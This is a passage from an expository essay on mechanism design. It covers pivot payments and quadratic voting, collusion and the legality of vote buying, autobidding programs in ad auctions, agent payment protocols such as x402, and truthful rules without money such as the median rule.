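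Income effects matter little when the sums are small, so the objection based on them is weak for a vote on street lamps but much stronger for a decision that could take away somebody's home.

### Losses that a total can hide

Under Tideman and Tullock's rule, if people would gain more from a park than the owner of a house would lose by its demolition, the house is demolished and the owner is paid nothing. They acknowledge this, point out that a majority can do the same, and suggest constitutional limits, such as allowing a proposal to take property only if it includes reasonable compensation. Such limits protect the owner by removing some decisions from the vote, which implies that the outcome with the highest total value isn't always the right one.

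Posner and Weyl argue that adding up what voters would pay protects minorities better than counting each person equally. Their example is Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure in which 52% of California's voters banned same-sex marriage. They assume that the supporters who made the difference, about 8% of voters, would have paid $400 each for the ban, and that the gay, lesbian and transgender opponents, about 4%, would have paid $20,000 each to stop it. If each vote had a 0.1% chance of tipping the result, the supporters would have bought 0.2 votes each and the opponents 10 each, so the opponents would have won easily despite being half as numerous.

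The dollar figures are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they changed a lot. The deeper objection is that a right to marry shouldn't depend on what anybody would pay. Posner and Weyl acknowledge that the ban would have passed under quadratic voting if the minority had been small enough or its opponents had felt strongly enough. They respond that societies recognise rights only when there is enough political support for them, and that courts protect some minorities and neglect others depending on who appointed the judges. This is a good argument for preferring quadratic voting to a bare majority, but it gives no reason to think the ban would have been right if its supporters had been willing to pay more.

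### Charges too small to matter

Tideman and Tullock estimated how much the pivot payments would raise if Americans used them to set the federal budget. A typical voter's payment would be about $1/N$ of their share of the cost, where $N$ is the number of voters, so the payments would total about one voter's taxes. In 1976 that was around $2,000 for the whole country, or a thousandth of a cent per person. They considered this waste too small to worry about.

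Like Clarke's estimate, this one assumes a quantity that can vary smoothly. In a yes-or-no vote, the average payment may be just as small, but a few people can owe large amounts. Suppose a proposal wins by $1,000 and one supporter offered $5,000. Without that offer, it would have lost by $4,000, so the supporter owes $4,000. Lalley and Weyl see such large, uncertain payments as one reason the pivot rule can't easily run on credits.

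Small payments also mean weak incentives. Under both the pivot payment and quadratic voting, a voter's expected gain from voting carefully is about as small as the expected charge. In quadratic voting, the rational voter with €1,000 at stake and a one-in-100,000 chance of tipping the result pays 0.0025 cents for 0.005 votes, and expects to gain 0.0025 cents on balance. Nobody would study the issue for that. So the third premise undermines the method in large electorates, because a charge small enough to be harmless is also too small to do much to make people report honestly.

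The usual reply is that people vote anyway. Posner and Weyl argue that if people buy votes from civic duty, or because they overestimate their influence, the vote totals are still right as long as these tendencies are unrelated to how much each person has at stake. They know of no evidence of such a link. But people with strong opinions may well overrate their influence more than others do, in which case their votes would exaggerate their stakes.

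In *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, Green and Laffont propose asking only a sample of the electorate when voters would have to spend effort finding out what they want. Each person in a sample of 1,000 is far more likely to change the result than one voter among millions, and so has more reason to think about the answer. The town then has to accept some sampling error, and most citizens have no vote on that question.

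### Collusion

Tideman and Tullock admitted that coalitions like Ann and Ben's could exploit their rule. For a good whose quantity can vary, they calculated that each member's gain rises with the square of the number of other members and the square of the gap between the member's assigned share of the cost and the benefit they get. But they suspected that their rule was less vulnerable than most voting methods, since coalitions are harder to organise when a ballot covers several things. Lalley and Weyl, however, call the rule extremely sensitive to collusion by even a very small group.

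Quadratic voting limits the damage from collusion. If $k$ people with equal stakes treat one another's gains as their own, each buys $k$ times as many votes as before. A pair therefore doubles its votes, and each member pays four times as much. Each member would do better by quietly buying only their original number, since the extra votes cost more than they are worth to that member alone. With a secret ballot, the partners can't check how many votes each member bought.

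Two voters can cut their costs by swapping votes. Suppose Ann wants to cast 8 votes on one question and Ben wants to cast 8 on another, which would cost each of them 64. If they each cast 4 votes on both questions, the totals stay the same and each pays 32. Georgescu and colleagues study deals of this kind, in which nobody in the coalition ends up worse off. In the credit version, the partners can spend what they save on more votes. With 100 credits each, Ann and Ben can cast 10 votes apiece on their own questions, or they can each split their credits evenly between the two questions, so that each question gets about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) analyses this deal for a programme in which the blockchain network Optimism funds projects after they have proved useful. Two colluding voters who each care about one project multiply their voting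 power by $\sqrt{2}$.

The same paper describes a worse problem for blockchain votes in general. Where nobody verifies identities, one person can split their tokens among any number of accounts. Ten votes cost 100 tokens from one account, but 10 tokens in total if split across ten accounts. A town with a voter roll avoids this problem, but a rich voter could still hand out dollar bills and ask friends to buy one vote each. Posner and Weyl therefore say that paying other people to vote would have to remain illegal even under quadratic voting.

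### A tax or a bribe

Posner and Weyl's scheme also charges money for votes, but it differs from vote buying in who receives the money and what the price reflects. Suppose a company would gain $1,000 from a plant that would cost each of 101 residents $100. Under majority rule, the company offers $2 to each of 51 residents for their votes. A resident who sees a 1% chance that their vote will be decisive expects to lose only $1 by selling it, so they accept. For $102, the company wins a decision that costs the residents $10,100, because each seller ignores the harm their vote might do to the other 100 residents.

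A pivot payment goes to the public purse, and nobody gives up their vote. If the company could take part in a ballot with pivot payments, it would have to pay $10,100 to win, the whole loss it imposes, so it would give up the plant. Under quadratic voting, the residents would outvote it by about ten to one. A bribe is cheap because the buyer pays only a few voters for something that hurts everyone, and both rules are designed to close the gap between the price and the harm. Posner and Weyl conclude that the taboo on vote-buying reflects its bad effects under majority rule and is no objection to a system that prices votes correctly.

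In the United States, federal law makes it a crime to pay people for voting in elections with federal candidates on the ballot. A voter's payment to the treasury is not that offence, but it may break other rules. The Twenty-fourth Amendment forbids denying anyone a vote in a federal election for failure to pay a poll tax or any other tax. In *Harper v. Virginia State Board of Elections* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a state violates the equal protection clause if it makes a voter's wealth or the payment of any fee an electoral standard. A defender of the pivot payment could argue that everyone may vote free of charge, and that only people who change the result pay. That argument is not available for quadratic voting with money, because a person who pays nothing has no votes.

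American courts do let money influence elections in other ways. Yablon (2017), in *Voting, Spending, and the Right to Participate*, describes how they judge election spending by free-speech principles and voting by a separate framework based on equal protection, and seldom connect the two. A rich citizen can therefore spend heavily to persuade other voters but can't buy a second vote.

Posner and Weyl accept that national use of quadratic voting would require a constitutional amendment, and hope for local experiments. The *Harper* ruling also applies to state elections, so official local votes with real money look doubtful too. Posner and Stephanopoulos (2016), in *Quadratic Election Law*, say the system fits awkwardly with American legal and political traditions, and look for modified versions that courts might allow, such as giving voters equal budgets of credits. Private bodies have more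 freedom, and companies already let investors buy more votes by buying more shares.

### One person, one vote

Some of Tideman's participants resisted the pivot payment although it was legal, manageable and cheap. They may simply have disliked something unfamiliar, but there is also a principled objection. A public decision binds people who voted against it. Under majority rule, the losers can see that the procedure gave them the same chance to influence the result as anyone else. If votes cost money, their chance depends partly on how much money they have, even when the decision is efficient.

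Posner and Weyl see voting as a procedure that helps a group make beneficial decisions, so they think the group should allow vote-buying if it improves those decisions. They cite shareholder votes as proof that people don't object to vote-buying in itself. The comparison is weak because shareholders choose how much to invest and can sell their shares if they dislike a decision, while few citizens can easily leave their country. Lalley and Weyl are more cautious about politics and advise against high-stakes uses without further, smaller experiments.

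Equal credits meet the objection about wealth, since everyone has the same budget, but they don't satisfy everyone who cares about political equality. On his Election Law Blog, the law professor Richard Hasen describes the original scheme as literal vote-buying and is sceptical about the credit version too. A voter who spends credits on gun control has fewer left for schools, and Hasen considers such trade-offs undesirable and probably too hard for voters to make rationally amid polarisation and disinformation. He thinks cumulative voting, in which people can give several of their votes to one candidate, is a less risky way to register strong feelings. He would rather see the quadratic rule used for publicly funded vouchers that voters give to election campaigns.

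## Payments between software agents

Conitzer and Sandholm, who also had doubts about payments in votes, wrote in 2002 that for software agents "it might be more desirable" to use mechanisms that don't rely on payments, but they didn't explain why. They might be right because a program's goals may not be quasilinear, the program may have no practical way to pay, the mechanism's operator may cheat, or the best outcome may be too hard to compute.

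Programs already make payments on a large scale in online advertising, where an auction runs each time somebody searches for a product. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that advertisers bought more than 90% of digital display ads through automated systems in 2025. Google's and Microsoft's search engines use a generalised second-price auction, in which the price of each ad is the next-highest bid from a different advertiser. Facebook uses VCG.

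The two formats can charge very different amounts. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, a page has three ad positions, and a bid of $1 is worth $1, $0.70 or $0.50 depending on the position. One advertiser bids $15 and $6 for its two ads, and another bids $10 and $8. Both formats show the ads with bids of $15, $10 and $8, in that order. Under the generalised second-price rule, the first advertiser pays $10 and the second pays $7.20. Under VCG, they pay $4.60 and $4.20. The second advertiser pays $4.20 because, without it, the first advertiser's $6 ad would have taken the second position, where it is worth 0.7 × $6.

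### Programs with spending targets

Many of the programs that bid in these auctions don't have quasilinear goals. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, describe how an advertiser typically instructs one. The advertiser asks for as much value as possible, such as clicks or sales, within a limit on spending. If ad $j$ is worth $v_j$ and costs $p_j$, and $x_j$ is 1 if the program wins it and 0 otherwise, the program maximises

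$$\sum_j x_j v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_j p_j \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j x_j v_j \ge \tau \sum_j x_j p_j,$$

where $B$ is a budget and $\tau$ is a target for the value that each dollar must bring in. An advertiser can set either limit or both. Maximising profit would require a dollar value for each click or sale, which many advertisers find hard to state.

A bidding program that maximises value, with money appearing only in its limits, gains nothing by saving money. Suppose Dan's program must get at least $1 of value for each $1 it spends, and two ads are for sale in separate second-price auctions. The first is worth $10 to Dan and the highest rival bid is $2. The second is worth $5 and the highest rival bid is $8. If the program bids Dan's true values, it wins only the first ad. If it doubles both bids, it wins both and gets $15 of value for $10, which still meets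 the target. A quasilinear bidder would prefer to win only the first ad, for a profit of $8 instead of $5. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) makes the same point about VCG, where bidding true values maximises profit but usually doesn't maximise value under a return target.

Second-price auctions still make the program's task simple. It should buy the ads that offer the most value per dollar until it reaches its budget. If it bids $m$ times its value for every ad, it wins exactly the ads that offer more than $1/m$ of value per dollar, so it only has to choose $m$. The program doesn't know future prices, so it adjusts $m$ as it goes, for example by lowering it when spending runs ahead of the budget.

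### How much value the auctions lose

When programs multiply their bids, ads can go to the wrong advertisers. Suppose Dan and Eve each want at least $1 of value per $1 spent. One ad is worth $100 to Dan and nothing to Eve, and another is worth $10 to Dan and $100 to Eve. If Dan's program multiplies his values by 20, it bids $200 for the second ad. Eve's program bids $100, so Dan gets both ads for $100 and meets his target, because they are worth $110 to him. Eve's program can't win the second ad without missing her target, since it would have to pay $200 for an ad worth $100. The two ads produce $110 of value instead of $200. Quasilinear bidders would have bid their true values, and each would have gotten the ad they valued more.

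Mehta's *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022) outlines a 2019 proof that when bidding programs have return targets, an equilibrium produces at least half of the best possible total value. Bidding true values never breaks a target of $1 of value per $1 spent, so no program needs to bid less than its true values. If the program that values an ad most doesn't win it, the winner therefore pays at least what the ad was worth to the program that values it most. The lost value is then at most the total payments, which the targets keep from exceeding the value that the bidders do get. Dütting and colleagues prove the same guarantee for VCG and the generalised second-price auction when advertisers bid for several positions at once.

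If the programs have budgets or different targets, researchers measure the total by *liquid welfare*, the sum of the most each bidder could pay for what it gets, given its limits. Aggarwal and colleagues report that simple learning programs can achieve at least half of the best liquid welfare while they are still adjusting their bids. This matters because, with three bidders, the adjustments can cycle forever.

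The example with Dan and Eve also has a good equilibrium. If Eve's program doubles its bid to $200 and Dan's program bids honestly, Dan can't afford the second ad within his target, and each of them gets the right ad. An operator would like to steer the programs to equilibria like this. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that this is NP-hard in general, meaning that a fast method for doing it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. It is even NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium produces noticeably more than half of the best total.

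Changing the auction can raise the guarantee slightly, from 50% to about 53% with two bidders. Mehta's auction always gives the ad to the higher bidder if that bid is at least 1.7 times the other, and otherwise does so with 60% probability. But Mehta also proved that the improvement disappears as the number of bidders grows, for every truthful auction that treats bidders alike and uses only their bids. With quasilinear bidders, no auction could beat VCG on total value, and this kind of randomness would only reduce it.

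An operator that knows the bidders' values can raise the guarantee to two thirds by adding each bidder's value to its bid before comparing them. Advertising platforms often estimate these values, because their own software predicts clicks and sales. Dan would then outscore Eve 210 to 200 for the second ad, but he would have to pay $190, which breaks his target. First-price auctions would be fully efficient for programs with return targets if each program set its bids by multiplying all its values by one number, but that isn't the programs' best strategy there. When they bid as they like, the guarantee is again a half.

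### Misreporting a budget

An advertiser can also give its own program false limits. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows that this can benefit the advertiser in second-price auctions. In the paper's example, Dan has a budget of $20, Eve has a budget of $49, and four ads are for sale.

| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 | Ad 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
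| Value to Dan | 2.10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to Eve | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If Dan reports his true budget, then in one equilibrium his program bids 70% of his values and Eve's bids 91% of hers. Dan gets the first two ads for $19.11 and Eve gets the other two for $35. Neither can afford another ad.

Now suppose Dan reports a budget of $10. His program can no longer pay $19.11 for the first two ads, and the programs may reach an equilibrium where he gets the first three for $10. In that equilibrium, his program bids his full values, so ads 3 and 4 together would cost Eve $50, which is $1 over her budget. Her program bids about 22% of her values and wins only ad 4. Dan's three ads are worth $72.10 to him, compared with $42.10 for the ads he got before.

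The lie doesn't guarantee this, because there is also an equilibrium in which Eve's program bids her full values, Dan's bids 49% of his, and Dan gets only the first ad. The equilibrium with three ads was also possible when he reported $20, so whether the lie helps him depends on which equilibrium the programs reach.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that first-price auctions have the same flaw, as does every auction that is truthful for profit-maximising bidders, treats bidders alike and gives the same result when all the bids double. With two advertisers, the temptation disappears if they value the ads similarly enough that they compete hard for all of them.

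Some auctions are truthful for bidders with private return targets. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies the sale of one item to bidders who maximise profit but refuse any price that gives them less than a target return. A bidder with value $v$ and target $r$ has utility $v - p$ if the price $p$ is at most the bidder's cap, $v/r$, and minus infinity otherwise. The paper shows that a deterministic truthful auction can depend essentially only on the caps.

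For example, suppose Eve values the item at $100 and needs a fivefold return, so her cap is $20. Dan values it at $40 and needs only to break even, so his cap is $40. If the seller runs a second-price auction on the caps, Dan wins and pays $20. Eve can't gain by exaggerating, because she would have to pay $40, which is above her cap. The auction stops being truthful only when two caps are equal, because the loser could then afford the price and would gain by reporting slightly more. Zhuang and colleagues construct truthful auctions by shifting the winning thresholds and payments by a small increment. Truthfulness reduces the total value, though, since the item goes to Dan, who values it less than half as much as Eve.

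If an owner tells a program to maximise profit, VCG works for it as it does for a person with quasilinear utility. Judging by the evidence from advertising, however, owners often prefer to give other instructions.

### Protocols for agent payments

Advertising platforms add up thousands of small charges to each advertiser's account and send a bill. Two programs that have never dealt with each other have no such account and need another way to pay. In 2002 the web had no working standard for this, although the designers of HTTP, its main protocol, had reserved status code 402 for "Payment Required".

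In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase used that code as the basis of a payment protocol, x402. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* describes how version 2, from December 2025, works over HTTP:

1. A program asks a server for something that costs money, and the server replies with the 402 code and its terms.
2. The program sends back a signed authorisation to pay.
3. The server reports that the payment has settled.

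Large payment companies now support x402. Dautner (2026), in *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, reports that American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe had joined the x402 Foundation by July 2026, when it began formal operations under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Block joined in September, and EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* reports that PayPal joined in November. Membership shows that these companies expect programs to pay each other, but it doesn't measure how much programs do so.

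Google announced another protocol, AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), in September 2025. It deals mainly with proving that a user has authorized a purchase. The user signs a digital mandate that records what the program may buy, and the seller can check the mandate.

The controls on spending are still crude. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) describes a plan by the internet company Cloudflare to give programs a balance in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. The controls apply to single payments and not to sequences of them, so a series of permitted payments can add up to something the owner would never have approved. When the article appeared in August 2026, users could only reserve names for their wallets, and some were complaining that others had taken names that weren't theirs.

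### What a VCG mechanism needs from a payment system

A VCG payment is harder to settle than an ordinary purchase. The x402 server sends its terms before the program signs anything, but nobody knows the size of a pivot payment until everyone has reported. If Cat's program could report 60 for the car park and then refuse to pay the 50 it owed, it could lie without penalty. The operator therefore has to collect a deposit first. When nobody places a negative value on any outcome, a pivot payment never exceeds the payer's own reported value for the chosen outcome, so a deposit equal to the program's highest reported value is enough. A program that can't raise the deposit can't report its full value, so the deposit acts as a budget limit.

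Transfer fees can also exceed the payments themselves. Suppose some programs use a VCG mechanism to share a server, and a typical payment is a tenth of a cent. If each transfer costs a cent, the fees are ten times the payments. The programs can add up what they owe and settle once a month, but then they need someone to keep the accounts, and a program might disappear before it settles.

Payment protocols also don't prevent false identities. In the earlier road example, a supporter who registered as two people paid nothing. A signature proves that a program controls an account, but not that two accounts have different owners. Opening a second account for a program is easy, so a VCG mechanism would need a way to check who owns each program, such as a register of companies.

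Even if all of this works, being able to pay doesn't change a program's goals. If an owner gives a program $20 to obtain a market report and doesn't tell it to save money, it will bid $20 in a second-price auction, even if the report would save the owner only $3. If the next bid is $12, the owner loses $9. To make the program quasilinear, the owner has to tell it what the report is worth and that each unspent dollar counts as much as a dollar of value. A strict spending limit would still cause problems, as private budgets do in auctions of several units.

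### Operators who add bids

The proof that honesty is best in a second-price auction assumes that the operator follows the rules. Suppose Dan bids $100 and the next bid is $60. A seller who can see the bids can invent a $99 bid and charge Dan $99. Dan sees only his own bid and the price, so he can't detect this. If he expects it, he is effectively in a first-price auction and should bid less than $100. Similarly, the operator of the residents' mechanism could tell Ann that Ben and Cat valued the car park more than they did, and charge her more than 15.

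Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) call an auction *credible* if the operator can't profit from breaking the rules in a way that no bidder would notice. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays their own bid. An ascending auction can also be credible, because a seller who keeps bidding against the last real bidder risks being left with the item. No sealed-bid auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue is both credible and dominant-strategy truthful.

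Distrust can also change the goals owners give their programs. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a finding by Mehta and Perlroth that an advertiser who wants to maximise profit may do better to give its program a spending target if it fears the operator will later change the auction's rules. Some programs that don't behave as if they had quasilinear utility may therefore belong to owners who do have it.

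Publishing all the bids would let everyone check the arithmetic, but not whether the bids were real. Blockchains, which are public records of transactions, have this problem. Users bid for limited space in each new block, and the computer that produces the block chooses which transactions go in. Suppose a block has room for three transactions. The two with the highest bids are carried out, and each pays the third-highest bid. The third transaction is included only to show the price. If users bid 10, 8 and 3, the producer collects 6. If the producer replaces the third transaction with one of its own that bids 7, it collects 14, and nobody can prove that the transaction was fake.

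Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, changed its fees in 2021 in a way that avoids this. Each transaction pays a base fee that depends on how full earlier blocks were, so bids in the current block can't affect it. The network destroys the base fee, so the producer has no reason to push it up. Users can add a tip for the producer, and when there are more transactions than a block can hold, tips work like bids in a first-price auction. Hao Chung and Elaine Shi proved that if blocks can fill up, no useful fee rule can both make honest bids best for users and leave a producer nothing to gain from a side deal with a single user. Destroying the fee also takes money out of the group, as the residents' pivot payments do.

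### When the best outcome is too hard to compute

An auction of 30 different items has more than a billion possible bundles, and finding the allocation with the highest total value is NP-hard in general. In practice, the operator has to use a faster method that finds a good allocation but not always the best one.

*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) shows that VCG payments generally don't keep participants honest when a shortcut replaces the exact search for the best outcome. The payments still make each participant want the highest total of their own true value and the others' reported values. But a shortcut may miss the highest total even when everyone is honest, so a participant may be able to get a higher total by lying.

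Suppose the residents' computer chooses the option with the largest single number in the table. Ann's 50 is the largest, so it chooses the park, which is worth 60 in total. Ben gets nothing and pays nothing. If he reports 51 for the library instead of 40, the computer chooses the library. Ann and Cat's total value falls from 60 to 30, so Ben pays 30 for something worth 40 to him. His lie gains him 10 and raises the total value by the same amount.

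A lie can do harm when others are lying too. In an example from Nisan and Ronen, a poor algorithm gives an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If they bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob. Bob would then want to bid even lower, and even Carol might end up with the item. Nobody has a dominant strategy, and the result depends on what the bidders expect each other to bid.

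Nisan and Ronen call an algorithm for auctions of several items *reasonable* if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. They prove that VCG payments are never truthful with a reasonable algorithm unless it always finds the best allocation. VCG payments are truthful if the designer limits the possible outcomes in advance and the algorithm finds the exact best among them. For example, the seller can offer all the items as a single lot and run a second-price auction. This is fast and truthful, but the winner may get an item that is useless to them and that somebody else wanted. For problems where the aim is to minimise costs, such as dividing up tasks, any truthful mechanism that uses VCG payments but isn't optimal can produce results arbitrarily far from the best.

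Their remedy is a *second-chance mechanism*. Ben reports 40 honestly and attaches an appeal that asks the computer to try again with 51. The computer runs the shortcut on both sets of numbers, compares the two results using the original reports, and picks the library because 70 is more than 60. If a participant thinks of a lie that would help, they can put it in the appeal for the mechanism to test. Honesty isn't strictly a dominant strategy, because there may be useful lies that nobody has thought of, but no participant knows of a better strategy. If everyone is honest, the result is at least as good as the one the shortcut alone would give.

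### Sharing the computation among the participants

VCG with pivot payments requires computing the best outcome for the whole group, and the best outcome with each participant left out in turn. If the operator's computer is too slow, the participants' programs could do this computation. Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, explain why having the programs do it gives them a new way to cheat.

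Ann wants the group's calculation to be right, because her utility rises with the group's total. But her payment of 15 depends on how much better Ben and Cat could have done without her. If Ann's program calculates what they could have done without her, it can report that it found nothing better for them than the library, and she pays nothing. Setting every $h_i$ to zero removes the problem, but the residents would then need their $140 subsidy.

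Parkes and Shneidman propose three ways to keep the programs honest. The simplest is to leave Ann out of the calculation that sets her payment. Ben's and Cat's programs work out the best they could have done without her, and the operator checks the value of each suggestion against the reports. A shared list of the best solutions so far can serve the same purpose if the operator accepts only improvements, because Ann can then add to the list but not remove anything.

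A second way is to have the programs only answer questions about their own preferences. In an ascending auction, for example, each program reports whether it would still buy at the current price. The operator must ensure that the answers are consistent, for instance by forbidding programs to withdraw bids. Any sequence of false answers then amounts to a false report of the program's preferences, which gains nothing in a truthful mechanism.

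The third is to give each piece of work to two programs. If their answers differ, the operator repeats the calculation and punishes whichever was wrong. The two programs could still give the same wrong answer, especially if they have the same owner, so the operator should also check some answers at random.

All three give a weaker guarantee than VCG with a central computer. They guarantee only that no program gains by departing from its instructions as long as the others follow theirs, even if it knows the others' values. The operator must also be able to receive each report directly. A program that passed on another's report could gain by exaggerating it, because VCG credits each participant with the value that the others report. Parkes and Shneidman acknowledge an awkward assumption, that computation takes enough effort to be worth sharing out but little enough that Ben and Cat will do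 Ann's calculation although they gain nothing from it.

### A proposal for supply chains

*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) proposes a distributed form of VCG for a retailer and its suppliers. It builds on the Consensus Planning Protocol, a method from internal Amazon papers. In that protocol, a coordinator proposes a plan and a set of prices, each party's program replies with the plan it would prefer at those prices, and the coordinator adjusts the proposal until the parties agree. Departments of one company have to take part, but outside suppliers may refuse or send false information, so the mechanism uses VCG payments to make suppliers willing to join and report honestly.

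In one example, a retailer needs 100 units and has two warehouses that can receive them. If the retailer chose alone, it would have 40 units sent to the first and 60 to the second. This would cost the retailer $220 in transport and the supplier $610, or $830 in total. The cheapest plan is to send 10 and 90, which costs the retailer $250 and the supplier $460, or $710 in total. The supplier's pivot payment is the $30 that this plan adds to the retailer's cost. With that payment alone, the supplier would keep the whole $120 saving, so the retailer also charges a fixed fee, here $50.

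The retailer can also present the mechanism as a price list. The table adds each price to the supplier's own costs.

| Units to each warehouse | Supplier's costs | Price of the plan | Total for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 (the retailer's order) | 610 | 0 | 610 |
| 30 and 70 | 560 | 60 | 620 |
| 20 and 80 | 510 | 70 | 580 |
| 10 and 90 | 460 | 80 | 540 |
| 0 and 100 | 470 | 90 | 560 |

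The prices depend only on the retailer's costs, so the supplier does best by choosing the plan that is cheapest for it, which is also the cheapest plan overall. The supplier never has to reveal its costs. It can submit a program that answers the coordinator's questions and keeps the reasons private. This is a favourable case for quasilinear utility because both parties are companies that care about profit and already do business with each other.

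The fee has to be below $120 or the supplier will keep to the original order, and the retailer doesn't know that figure in advance. Bergemann and colleagues suggest finding a suitable fee by experiment. Their proposal is theoretical, the example is invented, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies. Under the standard VCG payments, the retailer would receive $150, the supplier's saving, while the supplier would pay $30. An independent operator would have to cover the $120 difference, but here the retailer is the operator and would be paying itself.

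The retailer both runs the mechanism and takes part in it, which makes it hard for the supplier to trust the price list. Only the retailer knows its transport costs, so it could claim that the new plan costs it an extra $90 instead of $30. The supplier would then pay $140, including the fee, and would still accept because the plan saves it $150. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the supplier has no reason to lie, but they acknowledge that this double role may make the retailer less credible.

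## Truthful rules without payments

A group that can't charge its members, or doesn't trust whoever would collect the money, can still get honest reports in some situations. Designers have found truthful rules that aren't dictatorships by dropping one of the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem (three or more outcomes, unrestricted rankings and no use of chance), or by accepting a result that is only close to the best. Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, examine three cases where this works: choosing a point on a line, trading indivisible goods, and matching people with each other. The weakness of most such rules compared with VCG is that people can't use them to show how strongly they care.

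### Two options

Majority voting between two options is truthful. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat have ruled out the car park, and Ann prefers the park to the library. If Ben and Cat agree with each other, her ballot makes no difference. If they disagree, an honest ballot gets her the park and a false one gets her the library. Either way, she gains nothing by lying. The same argument works for a two-thirds majority or for weighted votes, because an extra vote for an option can never make it lose.

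With two options and no payments, a dominant-strategy truthful rule can use only the direction of each person's preference, so asking how strongly people care doesn't help. Suppose the park won if Ann said it was worth $1,000 more to her than the library, but lost if she said $1. If the true difference were $1, she would report $1,000 to get the park.

Groups that can divide their votes face the same temptation. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) discusses a result by Kikuchi and Koriyama about groups that can split their votes between the alternatives to reflect their members' opinions. Each group does best by giving all its votes to its members' favourite, as most American states do with their electoral votes, but the groups would be better off under a different way of casting the votes.

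A majority can pick the option with the lower total value, as the residents' choice between the park and the library showed. Under VCG, the library would win and Ben would pay 30. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) acknowledges that majority rule ignores intensity, but calls VCG a "nonstarter" in many applications because it involves vote buying. It therefore builds its practical mechanism for voters who all care equally.

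If a designer knows beforehand who has more at stake, weighted votes can recover some of the loss. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) cites several papers that link weighted majority rules to the highest expected welfare, and one by Azrieli that measures the "price of one-person-one-vote", the welfare a group loses by treating voters alike. But the weights stay fixed when stakes change, so if the residents' votes counted in proportion to their stakes in this decision (40 for Ben, 20 for Ann and 10 for Cat), Ben would also win every later vote, even those he hardly cared about.

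### Options along a line

Ann, Ben, Cat, Dan and Eve live on a straight road, at 100, 200, 300, 600 and 800 metres from its western end. They must choose where to put a bus stop, and each wants it as close to home as possible. Under the *median rule*, everyone reports their position and the stop goes at the middle one, which is Cat's house if everyone is truthful. Dan would like the stop further east. The table shows what he can achieve under this rule and under one that puts the stop at the average of the five reports.

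| Dan's report | Stop under the average | Stop under the median |
|---|---|---|
| 600 (honest) | 400 | 300 |
| 1,600 | 600 | 300 |
| 250 | 330 | 250 |

Under the average rule, Dan can bring the stop to his own door by reporting that he lives 1,600 metres along the road. Under the median rule, any report he makes east of 300 metres leaves the stop where it is, and any report west of 300 metres moves it further from him. The same is true for Eve, and for Ann and Ben with east and west swapped. Cat already has the stop at her house.

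The rule also resists collusion better than VCG does. To move the stop east, at least one of Ann, Ben and Cat has to report a position east of 300, and that person ends up walking further. So no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) defends this standard for settings where people can't pay each other, because someone who gains nothing has no reason to join the lie. The guarantee would fail if Dan could secretly pay Cat to lie.

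The median rule needs only *single-peaked* preferences, not distances. Preferences are single-peaked when the options have an order, each person has a favourite, and of two options on the same side of that favourite they prefer the nearer one. Preferences over a tax rate or a speed limit are often single-peaked. When everyone's preferences are, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote, so the cycles disappear. The residents can't use the median rule for their plot of land, because each of the three options is somebody's worst, and in a single-peaked order the middle option can't be anybody's worst.

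Under some other restrictions on rankings, only dictatorships are truthful. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* lists several for which researchers have shown this, including one that arranges the options around a circle instead of along a line.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed which rules are possible when each person reports only their favourite. A truthful, efficient rule that treats everyone alike must take the median of the reports and some fixed ballots. The designer chooses these ballots in advance, and there must be fewer of them than voters. Suppose the designer of the bus stop rule adds three fixed ballots at the western end of the road and one at the eastern end. The stop then goes to Ben's house. In general, this rule places the stop only as far east as four of the five people want. A town could use fixed ballots to make raising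 a tax harder than cutting it.

The median also gives the smallest total walking distance, since moving the stop away from Cat's house takes it further from at least three people and closer to at most two. But a metre may matter more to one person than to another. Suppose walking is painful for Eve, who would pay $10 to avoid each 100 metres of it, while the others would pay $1. With the stop at Cat's house, the walks cost the five a total of $56, including $50 for Eve. At Eve's house the total would be $20. VCG would put the stop there and charge her $14. The median rule can't reflect her pain unless the designer already knows about it and gives her extra votes.

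### Things that belong to one person

The theorem assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order, which isn't true when each person cares only about their own share. Four neighbours can divide four garden plots, one each, in 24 ways, but each neighbour is indifferent between all the divisions that give them the same plot.

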